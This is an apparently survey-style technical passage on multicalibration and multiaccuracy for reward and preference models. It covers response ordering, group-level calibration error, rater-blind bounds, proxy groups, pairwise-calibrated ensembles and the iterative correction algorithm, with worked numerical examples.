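The constant model is multicalibrated because its only prediction, 0.5, is the correct average for each group in G. Yet its squared distance from the true rates is five times that of the model that ignores age, so a stronger guarantee doesn't by itself mean a more informative model. But a developer needn't give up much accuracy to get the guarantee. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any starting model there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from p* is at most 6α greater. In our example, correcting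 the model that ignores age wherever it fails for an age group produces the true rates.

Multicalibration implies calibrated multiaccuracy only if G includes the whole population as one of its groups. Derhake, Devic and colleagues point out in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that a model can be calibrated in each of several groups that together cover the population and still be miscalibrated overall. Multicalibration also requires nothing of the model on cases outside every group.

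Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, fill in the steps between multiaccuracy and multicalibration with a single formula:

|average over all cases of g × w(f) × (Y − f)| ≤ α,

where w is a weight that depends on the prediction. If w is always 1, this is multiaccuracy. If w can pick out any narrow interval of predictions, it is multicalibration. In between, w can be f itself or a higher power of f.

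Adding the weight w = f already rules out systematic overconfidence within a group. For older raters, the model that ignores age predicts 0.7 on coding prompts, where the true rate is 0.6, and 0.3 on medical prompts, where the true rate is 0.4. The plain average of Y − f is zero, but the average weighted by f is (0.7 × −0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 2 = −0.02, so the model fails.

Calibrated multiaccuracy may be enough for a developer who only wants to predict which response will win. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines how accurate a model is when any prediction above 0.5 counts as a win for the first response. Its results are stated as correlations, which convert directly into rates of correct guesses. If some rule in the family guesses the outcome correctly 90% of the time, a perfectly multiaccurate model is right at least 80% of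 the time, and one that is also calibrated overall is right at least 90% of the time.

If the best rule is right only 75% of the time, multiaccuracy alone guarantees nothing. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that in some such cases, a multiaccurate model's output is useless for guessing the outcome, however we transform it. If the model is also calibrated overall, it is again at least as good as the best rule. They also argue that calibrated multiaccuracy is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy, while full multicalibration is considerably harder. These are theorems about yes-or-no outcomes in general, and the paper includes no experiments on reward models.

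The true probability p* is at the top of the order and satisfies multicalibration for every family. If the family is rich enough, p* is the only model that does. Suppose G has a separate group for each combination of recorded features. Within each group, the model makes a single prediction f and the average outcome is p*, so the error is |f − p*|. Multiaccuracy alone requires every such error to be zero, which already forces f = p*. In our example, adding the four combinations of age and topic to G would rule out every model in the table except the one with the true rates.

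This argument requires measuring the error within each group, without weighting it by the group's mass. If there were a million equally common combinations, each would have a mass of 0.000001, so any model would meet a weighted tolerance of 0.01. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and Kim and colleagues conclude that a small sample is not enough to protect every possible group, because that would require learning the truth about every case.

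The meaning of p* also depends on what the developer recorded. The rate of 0.8 for younger raters on coding prompts is an average over people who may have firm but opposing tastes. If the data identified each rater, p* could be close to 0 or 1 for each one. Without any information about the rater, p* would be the rate pooled across all raters, which matters for rater-blind models.

### What changes when the cases are pairs

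Unlike a label that records whether a loan was repaid, Y = 1 here means only that the first-listed response won, so its meaning changes when we swap the responses. Many datasets list the responses in random order to keep position from influencing the results. We derive the consequences below from the definitions, not from experiments.

Assume that a fair coin decides which response comes first and that raters don't care about position. Then p*(b,a) = 1 − p*(a,b). A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same symmetry, f(b,a) = 1 − f(a,b), because swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the score difference. If we average over the two orders for any rater and any pair, we get

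½ p*(a,b) + ½ p*(b,a) = ½ and ½ f(a,b) + ½ f(b,a) = ½.

A group defined only by features of the rater contains both orders of each pair of responses equally often. Its average outcome and average prediction are therefore both one half, and its multiaccuracy error is zero whatever the scores are. If we reversed the sign of every score, the model would favour the responses people disliked, but its multiaccuracy error would still be zero for women, men and every intersection of rater traits.

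For example, suppose older raters choose the longer reply 30% of the time and the model predicts 60%:

| | Prediction for first reply | Actual rate for first reply | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reply first | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Shorter reply first | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Random order, average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The same cancellation occurs for any group whose membership doesn't change when we swap the responses, such as medical prompts or pairs in which both responses exceed 200 words. If raters have a position bias and choose the first response 53% of the time, every Bradley–Terry reward model will have an error of 0.03. This error measures the raters' bias, not how well the scores reflect their preferences.

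One remedy is to order the responses by a fixed rule that ignores the rater's choice. If we always put the longer response first, the error for older raters is 0.3, as it should be. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* uses a fixed order to define groups of pairs. The rule must not depend on the human choice or the model's prediction. For example, it can order responses alphabetically by the names of the models that wrote them. The paper groups pairs by length, position and model family, but doesn't study groups of raters.

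The developer has to order the responses by a property on which preferences might differ, such as length, tone, or which model wrote the response. If a fixed rule is unrelated to what people care about, it works much like random ordering once we average over many different pairs. For example, if we sorted responses by their first letter, the longer reply would come first in about half of the pairs, and the errors would largely cancel again.

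The other remedy keeps the random order and crosses rater groups with features of the pair. Swapping the responses does change membership in the group "older raters, with the longer reply first", for which the table shows an error of 0.3. The group "older raters, with the shorter reply first" has an error of −0.3, so checking one is enough. For a Bradley–Terry reward model and raters without position bias, crossing gives the same answer as a fixed order that puts the longer reply first. Crossing is more convenient when there are several features to check, because each feature can orient the pair in its own way.

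Multicalibration is still a nontrivial requirement under random order, even without these remedies, because it applies separately to the cases that share a prediction. In the example, the model predicts 0.6 when the response it favours comes first. Older raters choose that response only 30% of the time, so the model is not multicalibrated. In effect, multicalibration over rater groups requires that each group choose the response the model favours as often as the model predicts.

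This check fails when a reward model gives every response the same score. Such a model always predicts 0.5, which under random order is the correct rate for every group of raters. The pooled model in the four-cell example with gender and age did this. Multicalibration over the four cells reveals its error of 0.3 in each cell when the concise reply is always first, but not when the order is random and the groups are defined by rater alone. A developer who wants to find hidden disagreement should therefore apply one of the remedies when using multicalibration too.

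### Shares of raters, not majority labels

The outcome Y is one rater's choice, so its average in a group is the share of that group's choices that go to the first response. Many pipelines use majority verdicts instead, which gives calibration a different target.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, showed that calibrating a model to majority labels can make it less calibrated to annotators' actual judgments. They used a small neural network and artificial data in three clusters. Annotators agreed completely on two clusters but split 70–30 on the third, so its majority label was always the same. The researchers applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, and fitted that number to the majority labels. This lowered the ECE measured against the majority labels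 from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard methods did about equally badly, and the errors were concentrated in the cluster where annotators disagreed.

Majority labels can also contradict each other when groups overlap. Suppose women choose a reply 60% of the time and raters over 65 choose it 40% of the time. If each group's majority sets its target, the target is 1 for women and 0 for raters over 65. Women over 65 belong to both groups, so no prediction for them can match both targets. A single majority label for all raters avoids the contradiction, but then we'd be checking predictions for the smaller group against other people's preferences. The groups' shares don't conflict, because each rater's choice counts as the same outcome in every group she belongs to, and p* matches every group's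 average at once.

Like ordinary calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration need only one rater per pair. Tao and colleagues didn't test preference models, but on four image and text classification benchmarks, they fitted temperature scaling to a single annotation per example and matched the calibration they got from the full distribution of annotations.

### Measuring the error on a finite sample

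Binned ECE mostly measures noise on small groups, so the worst ECE across groups can be a misleading measure of multicalibration error. Suppose a group has 100 comparisons spread evenly over ten bins, and the model predicts the true probabilities, all near 0.5. By chance alone, the observed rate in a bin of ten comparisons will typically differ from the prediction by about 0.12, so the group's ECE will also be about 0.12. With 10,000 comparisons, it would be about 0.013. The worst ECE among many groups will therefore tend to come from a small group whose error is large by chance.

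Derhake and colleagues note that a slight change in the predictions can change the ECE drastically. Two nearly identical predictions may fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary, and narrower bins contain fewer cases each.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* uses a measure without bins. For each group, it sorts the comparisons by predicted probability and keeps a running total of Y − f. If the model is calibrated, the total wanders around zero. If the model is overconfident or underconfident over some range of predictions, the total drifts. The error is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the curve, divided by the number of comparisons n. The paper then divides this by the noise expected from a calibrated model,

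noise = √(sum of f × (1 − f)) / n,

and takes the largest ratio over all groups. It treats a ratio of 4.71 or more as strong evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model would reach it with a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for all 100 comparisons in a group, and raters choose the first response in 50. The running total ends at −10, so the error is at least 0.1. The noise is √(100 × 0.24) / 100 = 0.049, which gives a ratio of about 2. That is not strong evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 comparisons and the same rates, the ratio is about 20. Because the ratio depends on group size, a tiny error in a huge group can produce a larger ratio than a serious error in a small one. The paper also reports the error as a percentage, which helps readers judge its size. Like the chi-squared test in the PRISM audit, the noise formula treats comparisons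 as independent, so the ratio would probably exaggerate the evidence if a few raters supplied most of a group's comparisons.

Papers also differ on whether to weight the worst group by its mass. Derhake and colleagues favour weighting, for much the same reason as Kearns and colleagues, but mention empirical work that leaves the groups unweighted. Weighted and unweighted figures aren't comparable.

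We can't tell from the worst group's score, even if it is exact, how much a model would have to change. Derhake and colleagues constructed a case in which every group is within a small weighted distance of calibration, but halving the worst distance requires a large change to the predictions, because the groups overlap and their corrections conflict. A natural alternative is to measure the distance from the model to the nearest perfectly multicalibrated one. They proved that in some cases no finite sample can determine this distance, since an arbitrarily small change in p* at a single point can move the distance from zero to 0.3 or more. They proposed a smoothed version that can be estimated from a finite sample, and showed that it is equivalent to a distance based on the intersections of the groups.

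## Can the guarantee hold when the model does not know who the rater is?

If two groups of raters disagree about the same pairs, a model whose input contains nothing about the rater can't be accurate for both groups, no matter how much data it has. Ordinary reward models have no such input, so a developer who wants a guarantee for groups of raters has to give the model information about the rater or settle for a different guarantee.

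### Why a rater-blind model must fail someone

Suppose two groups of raters judge the same pairs of replies. Each pair has a concise reply and a detailed one, and the concise reply always comes first. One group prefers the concise reply with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3.

A rater-blind model makes the same prediction for a pair whoever judges it, so its average prediction m is the same for both groups. Its errors are |m − 0.8| and |m − 0.3|. These add up to at least 0.5, the distance between the two rates, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. For any two groups with rates p₁ and p₂ that judge the same pairs,

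larger of the two errors ≥ |p₁ − p₂| / 2.

Only m = 0.55 reduces the larger error to 0.25. Ordinary training instead produces the pooled rate, which is 0.55 only if both groups supply the same number of comparisons.

The proof doesn't require the two groups to be disjoint. In a family of groups that judge the same pairs, the worst error is therefore at least half the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. Adding intersections to the family can widen that gap but never narrow it. A developer can estimate this minimum error before training a model. In the safety ratings described earlier, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the same conversation unsafe. If we take those shares as the true rates, any rater-blind estimate for that conversation is off by at least 17 percentage points for one of the two groups.

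The same limit applies to multicalibration at each predicted value. Both groups judge the same pairs, including all those with a prediction of, say, 0.6, so the bound applies to their rates on those pairs.

Weighting errors by each group's share of the population hides this limit, as it hides other errors in small groups. If the group with a rate of 0.3 makes up 2% of the population, the pooled prediction of 0.79 meets a weighted tolerance of 0.01.

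The bound also changes if the groups judge different pairs, as they may when raters write their own prompts. Let D be the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. The larger error is then at least (|p₁ − p₂| − D) / 2. For example, if older raters ask more medical questions, a rater-blind model can get closer to their average by predicting differently on medical prompts. But if older and younger raters disagree about the same medical prompts, the original bound applies to those prompts.

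Under random response order, a reward model that gives every response the same score is calibrated for every group of raters. But it is useless for training, because equal scores leave the policy unchanged. Once the model scores one response higher, requiring multicalibration makes the bound apply again, because the two groups choose that response at different rates.

The original theory avoids this problem because it defines groups by features that the model can also use, so the true probability given those features is always a multicalibrated prediction. A preference model that does not see who the rater is can still be multicalibrated for groups defined by the prompt and the responses, such as medical prompts, because predicting the pooled preference rate for each pair satisfies the guarantee.

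### Telling the model about the rater

The most direct solution is to add rater features to the input. The model can then predict that raters prefer the concise reply with probability 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the concise reply's reward is 1.39 higher than the alternative's for the first group and 0.85 lower for the second.

Rater features have to interact with features of the response to affect the predicted preference. If the score is s(prompt, response) + t(rater), then t(rater) is the same for both responses and cancels when we subtract their scores, so the preference model is still rater-blind. A term such as age multiplied by response length doesn't cancel when the responses differ in length.

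The bound still applies to any trait the model doesn't receive. A model that receives a rater's age but not her education must make the same prediction for graduates and non-graduates of the same age. The developer also needs rater features every time the model scores a response, and must choose whose to enter when the score will train a policy that serves many people.

### Guessing membership from other features

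Many datasets don't record the traits that define the groups. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound a classifier's error in such groups using proxies, rules that guess group membership from the recorded features.

In their setting, the developer has features and outcomes but no group labels. Someone else has features and group labels but no outcomes, and uses them to train a proxy ĝ for each group g. The developer receives the proxies and their error rates. If e is the share of people whom ĝ misclassifies, then

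weighted error in g ≤ weighted error in ĝ + min(e, √(e × MSE)),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the outcome. The developer can compute everything on the right-hand side without knowing who belongs to g.

This holds because the weighted error is the average of g × (f − Y), and replacing g with ĝ changes that average only through the people whom the proxy misclassifies. Since f − Y lies between −1 and 1, the change is at most e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the other limit, √(e × MSE), which is smaller when the MSE is below e. A similar bound holds for the group's weighted ECE, and so for multicalibration.

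On preference data, the MSE usually does little to tighten the bound. If raters split 60–40 on every pair, even a perfect prediction made without knowing the rater has an MSE of 0.24, because each outcome is 0 or 1. So unless the proxy is very poor, its error rate determines how much the bound loosens.

The loss is much larger inside a small group. For a group with 6% of the population, a proxy that misclassifies 2% of people adds 0.02 to the weighted bound and 0.33 to the bound on the error inside the group. A proxy that puts nobody in the group would misclassify only 6% of people, so a low error rate doesn't show that a proxy can identify the group's members.

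Bharti and colleagues tested their method on census records and chest X-rays. They hid some traits from the model, trained proxies for them, then corrected the model to be multicalibrated over the proxy groups. For decision trees, the table gives their upper bounds on the worst weighted ECE in any true group.

| Task | Hidden traits | Bound before correction | Bound after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
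| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

In the insurance task, the records included whether a person had given birth in the past year, which helped the proxies identify women. On the X-rays, a neural network had a bound of about 0.12 before any correction. Its calibration error over the proxy groups was only about 0.03, so correction made little difference, and most of the remaining bound came from the proxies.

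These bounds can be uninformative for small groups, because a group's weighted error can't exceed its share of the population. A bound of 0.13, for example, adds nothing for a group that makes up less than 13% of the population. Bounds for individual groups can be tighter than the worst one. In the income task, for instance, the proxy for Black women misclassified only 2.7% of people. Correcting the model over proxy groups may not lower the bound. Bharti and colleagues proved that the bound can't rise under a demanding condition: the MSE doesn't rise, and the new model's largest error over the proxy groups is below the old model's smallest.

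None of these experiments used preference data, where the method has a further problem. If two groups judge the same pairs, the prompt and responses contain no information about which group a rater belongs to, so a proxy that uses only those features can't do better than guessing. In our example with equal groups and a constant prediction of 0.55, the formula then gives an upper bound of 0.70 on the error inside each group, while the actual error is 0.25. Proxies become useful only when the record has clues about the rater, such as her earlier choices or the way she writes her prompts.

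Inferring race or sex from such clues can also compromise people's privacy. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using proxies only to assess and improve fairness. They argue that models often pick up sensitive traits indirectly anyway.

### Relying on a learned representation

A proxy bound gets worse as group membership gets harder to guess, even if the model makes no systematic errors. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* is about language models that predict which of two responses a person will prefer. It gives a different bound, under which a model can be accurate for a group that nobody can identify.

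The method, CallM, corrects the model's predictions using a learned representation, a list of numbers computed from the two responses together with the model's original prediction. It can multicalibrate only over functions of that representation, while the groups we care about are defined on the prompt and the responses themselves. Let g be such a group, and let h be a function of the representation that serves as a stand-in for it. Among cases whose predictions fall in an interval B, the error inside g is at most

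[ατ + P(B) × (hidden error × hidden membership + mismatch × visible error)] / P(g and B).

The first term, ατ, is the calibration error the method still allows for the stand-in h, where α is the tolerance and τ measures sampling noise.

The second term is the product of hidden error and hidden membership. Hidden error is the typical size of the part of the model's systematic error that the representation can't predict. Hidden membership is the typical size of the part of membership in g that the representation can't predict.

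In the third term, mismatch is the typical distance between h and the best guess at membership that the representation allows. Visible error is an upper limit on the systematic error that could still be predicted from the representation after the correction. This limit is small if the tolerance is small and the functions available to the method can express that error.

The proof splits the model's error and the group's membership each into a part that the representation predicts and a remainder. The cross terms average to zero, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the remaining terms by the two products.

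The product of hidden membership and hidden error is small if either factor is small, so the method doesn't have to recover membership. Suppose a model overrates responses from its own model family only because that family writes long replies, and the representation captures length but not which family wrote each reply. Hidden membership is large, but hidden error is zero. Once the method corrects the predictions for length, the visible error is also gone, and the model no longer overrates the family's responses.

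The paper also proves that the second term can't be removed in general. It gives an example for a group of mass p and any ρ up to half the smaller of p and 1 − p. The outcome rate is 1/2 + ρ/p inside the group and 1/2 − ρ/(1 − p) outside it. The representation is the same for every case, and the model always predicts one half. The model is calibrated overall, and the first and third terms are zero, but the error inside the group is exactly ρ/p. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.125, the rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so the error is 0.25.

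A corollary shows that if a developer adds membership of g to the representation and lets the method use it directly, hidden membership and mismatch both become zero, and the limit on the error inside the group falls to ατ / P(g and B). This limit is about 0.02 when α = 0.01, the group is 6% of the population, and the predictions are near one half and all fall in one interval. In the paper's experiments, adding group membership in this way reduced the measured error for groups defined by response length by about a third on average.

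The paper's groups consist of response pairs, so the developer can usually compute which groups a pair belongs to from the pair itself, and a richer representation can reduce both hidden quantities.

To apply the theorem to groups of raters, we have to count the rater as part of each case, even though the representation leaves her out. In our example with equal groups and a prediction of 0.55, the model is off by 0.25 in each group, in opposite directions. The representation contains no information about the direction, so the hidden error is 0.25. Hidden membership is 0.5, the standard deviation of a 0/1 variable with equal odds, and the other two terms can be zero. The limit is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.25, which equals the error that no rater-blind model can avoid.

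Better representations of the text can't reduce this figure, because the two groups read the same text. Giving the model the rater's group as input does reduce it, but the model is then no longer rater-blind. So CallM can protect an unnamed group of raters from errors that follow from the text, such as overrating long replies for everyone, but it can't correct errors that arise because the groups disagree.

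### Matching the split without any groups

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) does not use groups. They argue that people's preferences vary with context, that raters who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that dividing raters finely may leave too little data in each group.

They replace the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. On each pair, every function votes for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

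average of (share of votes for a − share of raters who prefer a)² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting policy. With ε = 0.01, the typical error on a pair is 0.1.

Unlike in ordinary calibration, errors on different pairs can't cancel here, so the average error on any group of pairs with mass μ is at most √(ε/μ). This holds even if nobody lists the groups. For example, if ε = 0.01 and a group contains a quarter of all pairs (μ = 0.25), its average error is at most 0.2.

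An ensemble can also match preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can't. In the earlier three-response example, raters preferred A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C only 50% of the time. An ensemble of four reward functions reproduces all three figures if the functions rank the responses ABC, CBA, CAB and BCA, with respective weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

For a single prompt with m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough for a perfect match, so three responses need at most four functions. But Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such an ensemble, even when given the exact split on every pair.

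An approximate match needs few functions. For any ε > 0, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated, however many prompts and raters there are. So 25 functions are enough for ε = 0.01, and 5 for ε = 0.05. The proof uses an ensemble made of the reward functions of k randomly drawn raters. If a share p of all raters prefers response a, the share among the k has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). This variance is the expected squared error, so at least one draw has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k) across prompts. But nobody observes the raters' reward functions, so the theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, not how to build it.

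Another theorem limits the weight of functions that disagree with most people. A function's disagreement score is the probability that it disagrees with a random rater on a random pair. For any β of 2 or more, a function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score, plus (β + 1)√ε. The outliers' total weight is at most 1/(β − 1), and the developer can remove them with a limited loss of calibration.

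This result is weak when raters disagree often. If a quarter of raters are in the minority on an average pair, every function has a disagreement score of at least 0.25. With β = 4, the threshold is then at least 1, so no function can count as an outlier. With any smaller β, the theorem allows outliers to have more than a third of the weight. Pruning is also risky for minorities, because a function that accurately represents unusual tastes will have a high disagreement score.

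Halpern and colleagues also bound the gap between an ensemble's error on a sample of N pairs and its expected error on new pairs. With high probability, the gap is at most about √(2d′ log(eN/d′) / N), plus a small term that depends on how certain we want to be. Here d′ = 20(d + 1)k × log(2(d + 1)k), and d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that a single reward function can make. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, we would need more than a billion pairs to guarantee a gap below 0.1. Bounds like this usually greatly overestimate the gap, but this one can't guarantee a small gap for an ensemble trained on a dataset of realistic size.

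Noise in the observed splits also raises the measured error. If n raters judge each pair, the measured error exceeds the true error by the average of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share of raters who prefer one response. With four raters and a true split of 60–40, even a perfect ensemble would have a measured error of 0.06. The excess is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

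### Training the ensemble

Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time. They fit the first to the observed splits with squared error. They fit each later one to the residual, which is the observed split minus the current share of votes, and then recompute all the weights. During training, a logistic function of the score difference replaces the all-or-nothing vote. For example, if 70% of raters prefer A and the first function votes for A, the residual is −0.3, so the next function is pushed towards B. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then match the split. This procedure is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the small ensemble that exists according to the theory.

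They trained eight functions per dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

PersonalLLM's ten "raters" are scores from models, while the other datasets have human raters. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions had lower error on prompts held out of training than any single voting function could achieve. The gains levelled off at about six functions. The functions in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another, though less so on Reddit TL;DR.

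A single voting function is easy to beat on some of these datasets. The best such function always picks the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of m² on a pair with a minority share of m. Predicting one half gives (0.5 − m)², or m² + 0.25 − m, so it does better on average whenever the average minority share is above 0.25. The reported average is 0.37 for MultiPref and, narrowly above the threshold, 0.26 for HelpSteer2. An equally weighted ensemble of one function and its exact reverse would predict one half on every pair and beat the single function on both datasets without having learned anything. The results on the other two datasets are more informative. A more useful baseline would be the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can also express a 70–30 split.

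### Why matching the split doesn't protect a named group

An ensemble that matches the overall split perfectly is not guaranteed to be accurate for any particular group of raters. In the example at the start of this section, if the groups are the same size, an ensemble that gives 55% of its votes to the concise reply is perfectly pairwise calibrated. Its vote share is off by 0.25 for each group, however, because the ensemble is also rater-blind.

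The functions in the ensemble also don't have to correspond to real people. Suppose raters split 50–50 on whether a reply should be concise, and 50–50 on whether it should be formal. Half might want concise, formal replies and the other half detailed, casual ones. An ensemble with one function for concise, casual replies and another for detailed, formal ones matches both splits, but neither function represents any rater's preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same splits, so they don't try to recover the real one.

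The ensemble can still keep minority tastes from disappearing. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate policy on each function, then showing users several responses, choosing a policy to suit each user, or drawing a policy at random according to the ensemble's weights. A random draw roughly preserves the raters' split if each policy nearly always produces the response that its own function prefers.

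A developer could make the ensemble accurate for a named group by giving that group its own weights, so that the concise reply gets 80% of the votes for one group and 30% for the other. She would need comparisons labelled with the raters' groups to choose those weights, but pairwise calibration was meant to work without such labels.

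## How is a preference model made multicalibrated, and how well has it worked?

A developer can make a trained preference model multicalibrated by repeatedly finding a group and a range of predictions where the model is wrong on average, then shifting those predictions. This procedure always stops. In experiments on language models that judge pairs of responses, it greatly reduced the errors for groups of pairs when tens of thousands of comparisons were available, but those experiments did not define groups by rater. After correction, the probabilities may no longer come from a single score per response, which is a problem for anyone who needs a reward model.

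### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed the algorithm for predictions about individuals. To use it on preference data, a developer needs comparisons that she did not use for training, a record of the features that define the groups, and a fixed response order. She then does the following:

1. Sort the model's predictions into narrow bands, such as 0.60 to 0.65.
2. For each group and each band, take the comparisons that fall in both. We call this set a slice. Compute its mass m (its share of all comparisons) and its average residual Δ, which is the average of Y − f.
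3. Stop if no slice has both a mass of at least 2% and an average residual of at least 0.15 in either direction. (These limits are for illustration, and a developer would usually want stricter ones.)
4. Otherwise, choose the slice with the largest m × Δ² among those that exceed the limits, and add Δ to every prediction in it. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
5. Write down the group, the band and the shift, and return to step 1 with the new predictions.

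Suppose women over 65 without a degree make up 6% of the data, and a third of their comparisons have predictions between 0.60 and 0.65, averaging 0.62. If the women chose the first response in only 47% of those comparisons, the slice has a mass of 2% and an average residual of −0.15, so the algorithm lowers the slice's predictions by 0.15.

To correct a new comparison, the developer applies the recorded shifts in the order the algorithm made them. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode doesn't output a list of these shifts, although new cases can't be corrected without it. The developer also needs to know which groups each new case belongs to.

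The fixed response order also keeps the two predictions for a pair from contradicting each other. If the data contained both orders, the algorithm could raise the prediction for (a,b) without lowering the one for (b,a).

### Why it stops

Each correction lowers the model's squared error by a known amount. If we shift the predictions in a slice by Δ, the average squared error there becomes

average of (Y − f − Δ)² = average of (Y − f)² − 2Δ × average of (Y − f) + Δ².

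The average of Y − f in the slice is Δ, so the last two terms add up to −Δ². The slice contains a share m of all comparisons, so the overall squared error falls by mΔ². Replacing predictions below 0 with 0 and predictions above 1 with 1 can only lower the error further, because Y is always 0 or 1.

Correcting a slice with a mass of 2% and a residual of 0.15 lowers the squared error by 0.02 × 0.15² = 0.00045. If the starting model always predicts one half, its squared error is 0.25. Since squared error can't go below zero, there can be at most 555 such corrections (0.25 / 0.00045, rounded down).

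This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups or on how much they overlap. A correction for women may partly undo an earlier one for raters over 65, but each correction still reduces the total error. The final model is also fairly simple, because it consists of the starting model and at most 555 corrections, each defined by a group, a band and a shift.

The actual number of corrections is often much smaller because raters' choices aren't fully predictable. If the true probability on every comparison is 0.4 or 0.6, no model can have a squared error below 0.24, so a model that starts at 0.25 needs at most 22 corrections of this size. An overconfident model can start above 0.25 and need more.

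Detommaso and colleagues describe a version that rounds all predictions to a grid after each correction. It stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds, where α is the maximum allowed value of a group's average squared calibration gap times the group's share of the data. With α = 0.01, the limit is 40,000 rounds.

These proofs apply to the data used for the corrections. Whether the result also holds for new comparisons depends on how many comparisons each slice contains.

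### Searching with a learner

Checking every slice becomes impractical when the family is large. With 20 bands and the 531,440 conjunctions of 12 yes-or-no attributes, each round would require checking more than 10 million slices.

A developer can instead train a learner to predict the residual Y − f from the current prediction and features of the rater and the pair. For example, a decision tree might split the comparisons by whether the rater is over 65, whether the longer reply comes first, and whether the prediction is above 0.6. Each leaf is then a slice, and its average residual is the shift.

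The learner doesn't have to find the worst slice. Suppose it finds any function h that correlates with the residual, and we add h times the best constant to the predictions. The squared error falls by

(average of h × (Y − f))² / average of h².

If h is 1 inside a slice and 0 outside it, this equals mΔ², as before. If h stays between −1 and 1 and the average in the numerator has an absolute value of at least 0.01 at every step, each step lowers the error by at least 0.0001, so a model whose error starts at 0.25 needs at most 2,500 steps.

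A learner that can always find such a function when a bad slice exists is called a weak agnostic learner. No efficient one is known for some simple group families, so in practice the guarantee covers only the errors the chosen learner can detect.

### The multiaccuracy version

Multiaccuracy needs no bands, because it only requires the right average in each group. The developer can get it from a single regression instead of hundreds of corrections. She keeps the model's original score difference as a fixed term and adds a constant λ for each group:

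log-odds of the new prediction = log-odds of the old prediction + sum of λ over the groups the case belongs to.

She then chooses the constants that minimise the cross-entropy loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each constant is zero, so the average of g × (f − Y) is zero for every group g. Detommaso and colleagues prove this for both logistic and linear regression.

The regression handles overlapping groups because it fits all the constants together, but it can't correct errors that cancel within a group. The overconfident model in the earlier table already had the right average for each age group, so a linear regression would leave it unchanged.

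### Corrected probabilities may not fit any score

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response one score, so the score differences around any loop of responses must add up to zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

The correction algorithm changes the probabilities of pairs, and the results may not match any set of scores for the replies. Suppose a third of a group's raters rank three replies ABC, a third rank them BCA, and a third rank them CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If G separates the three kinds of pair, the algorithm will correctly predict 2/3 for each. Each prediction implies a score difference of 0.69, so the differences add up to 2.08 around the loop. No scores can produce this, because their differences around a loop must add up to zero. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which gives a probability of 0.5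 and an error of 0.17 for each pair.

The same problem can occur without a cycle. Suppose three replies have 100, 200 and 300 words and equal scores, and we correct for length by adding 0.4 to the log-odds of the longer reply in every pair. The 300-word reply is then 0.4 ahead of the 200-word reply, which is 0.4 ahead of the 100-word reply. If each reply had a single score, the longest would have to be 0.8 ahead of the shortest, but the correction puts it only 0.4 ahead. If we instead add 0.004 per word to each reply's score, the differences are consistent.

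A developer has several ways to deal with this, which follow from the definitions but which the experiments below don't test:

- She can keep the pairwise probabilities and do without scores. This is enough if she only wants to compare two responses at a time, as in an evaluation.
- She can allow only corrections to individual scores. For example, she can add a constant to the score of every response that cites a source, and fit the constant by logistic regression. The average residual is then zero among pairs in which only one response cites a source, if that response comes first. She can fit a separate constant for raters over 65. But because these corrections can't vary by prediction band, they generally achieve multiaccuracy and not multicalibration.
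- She can run the full algorithm, fit new scores to the corrected probabilities, and audit the result. In the cyclic example, this would undo the correction completely.
- She can use several reward functions with weights, like the ensembles described earlier. Three functions that rank the replies ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal weights, reproduce the cycle exactly.

Temperature scaling avoids the problem because it multiplies every score difference by the same number.

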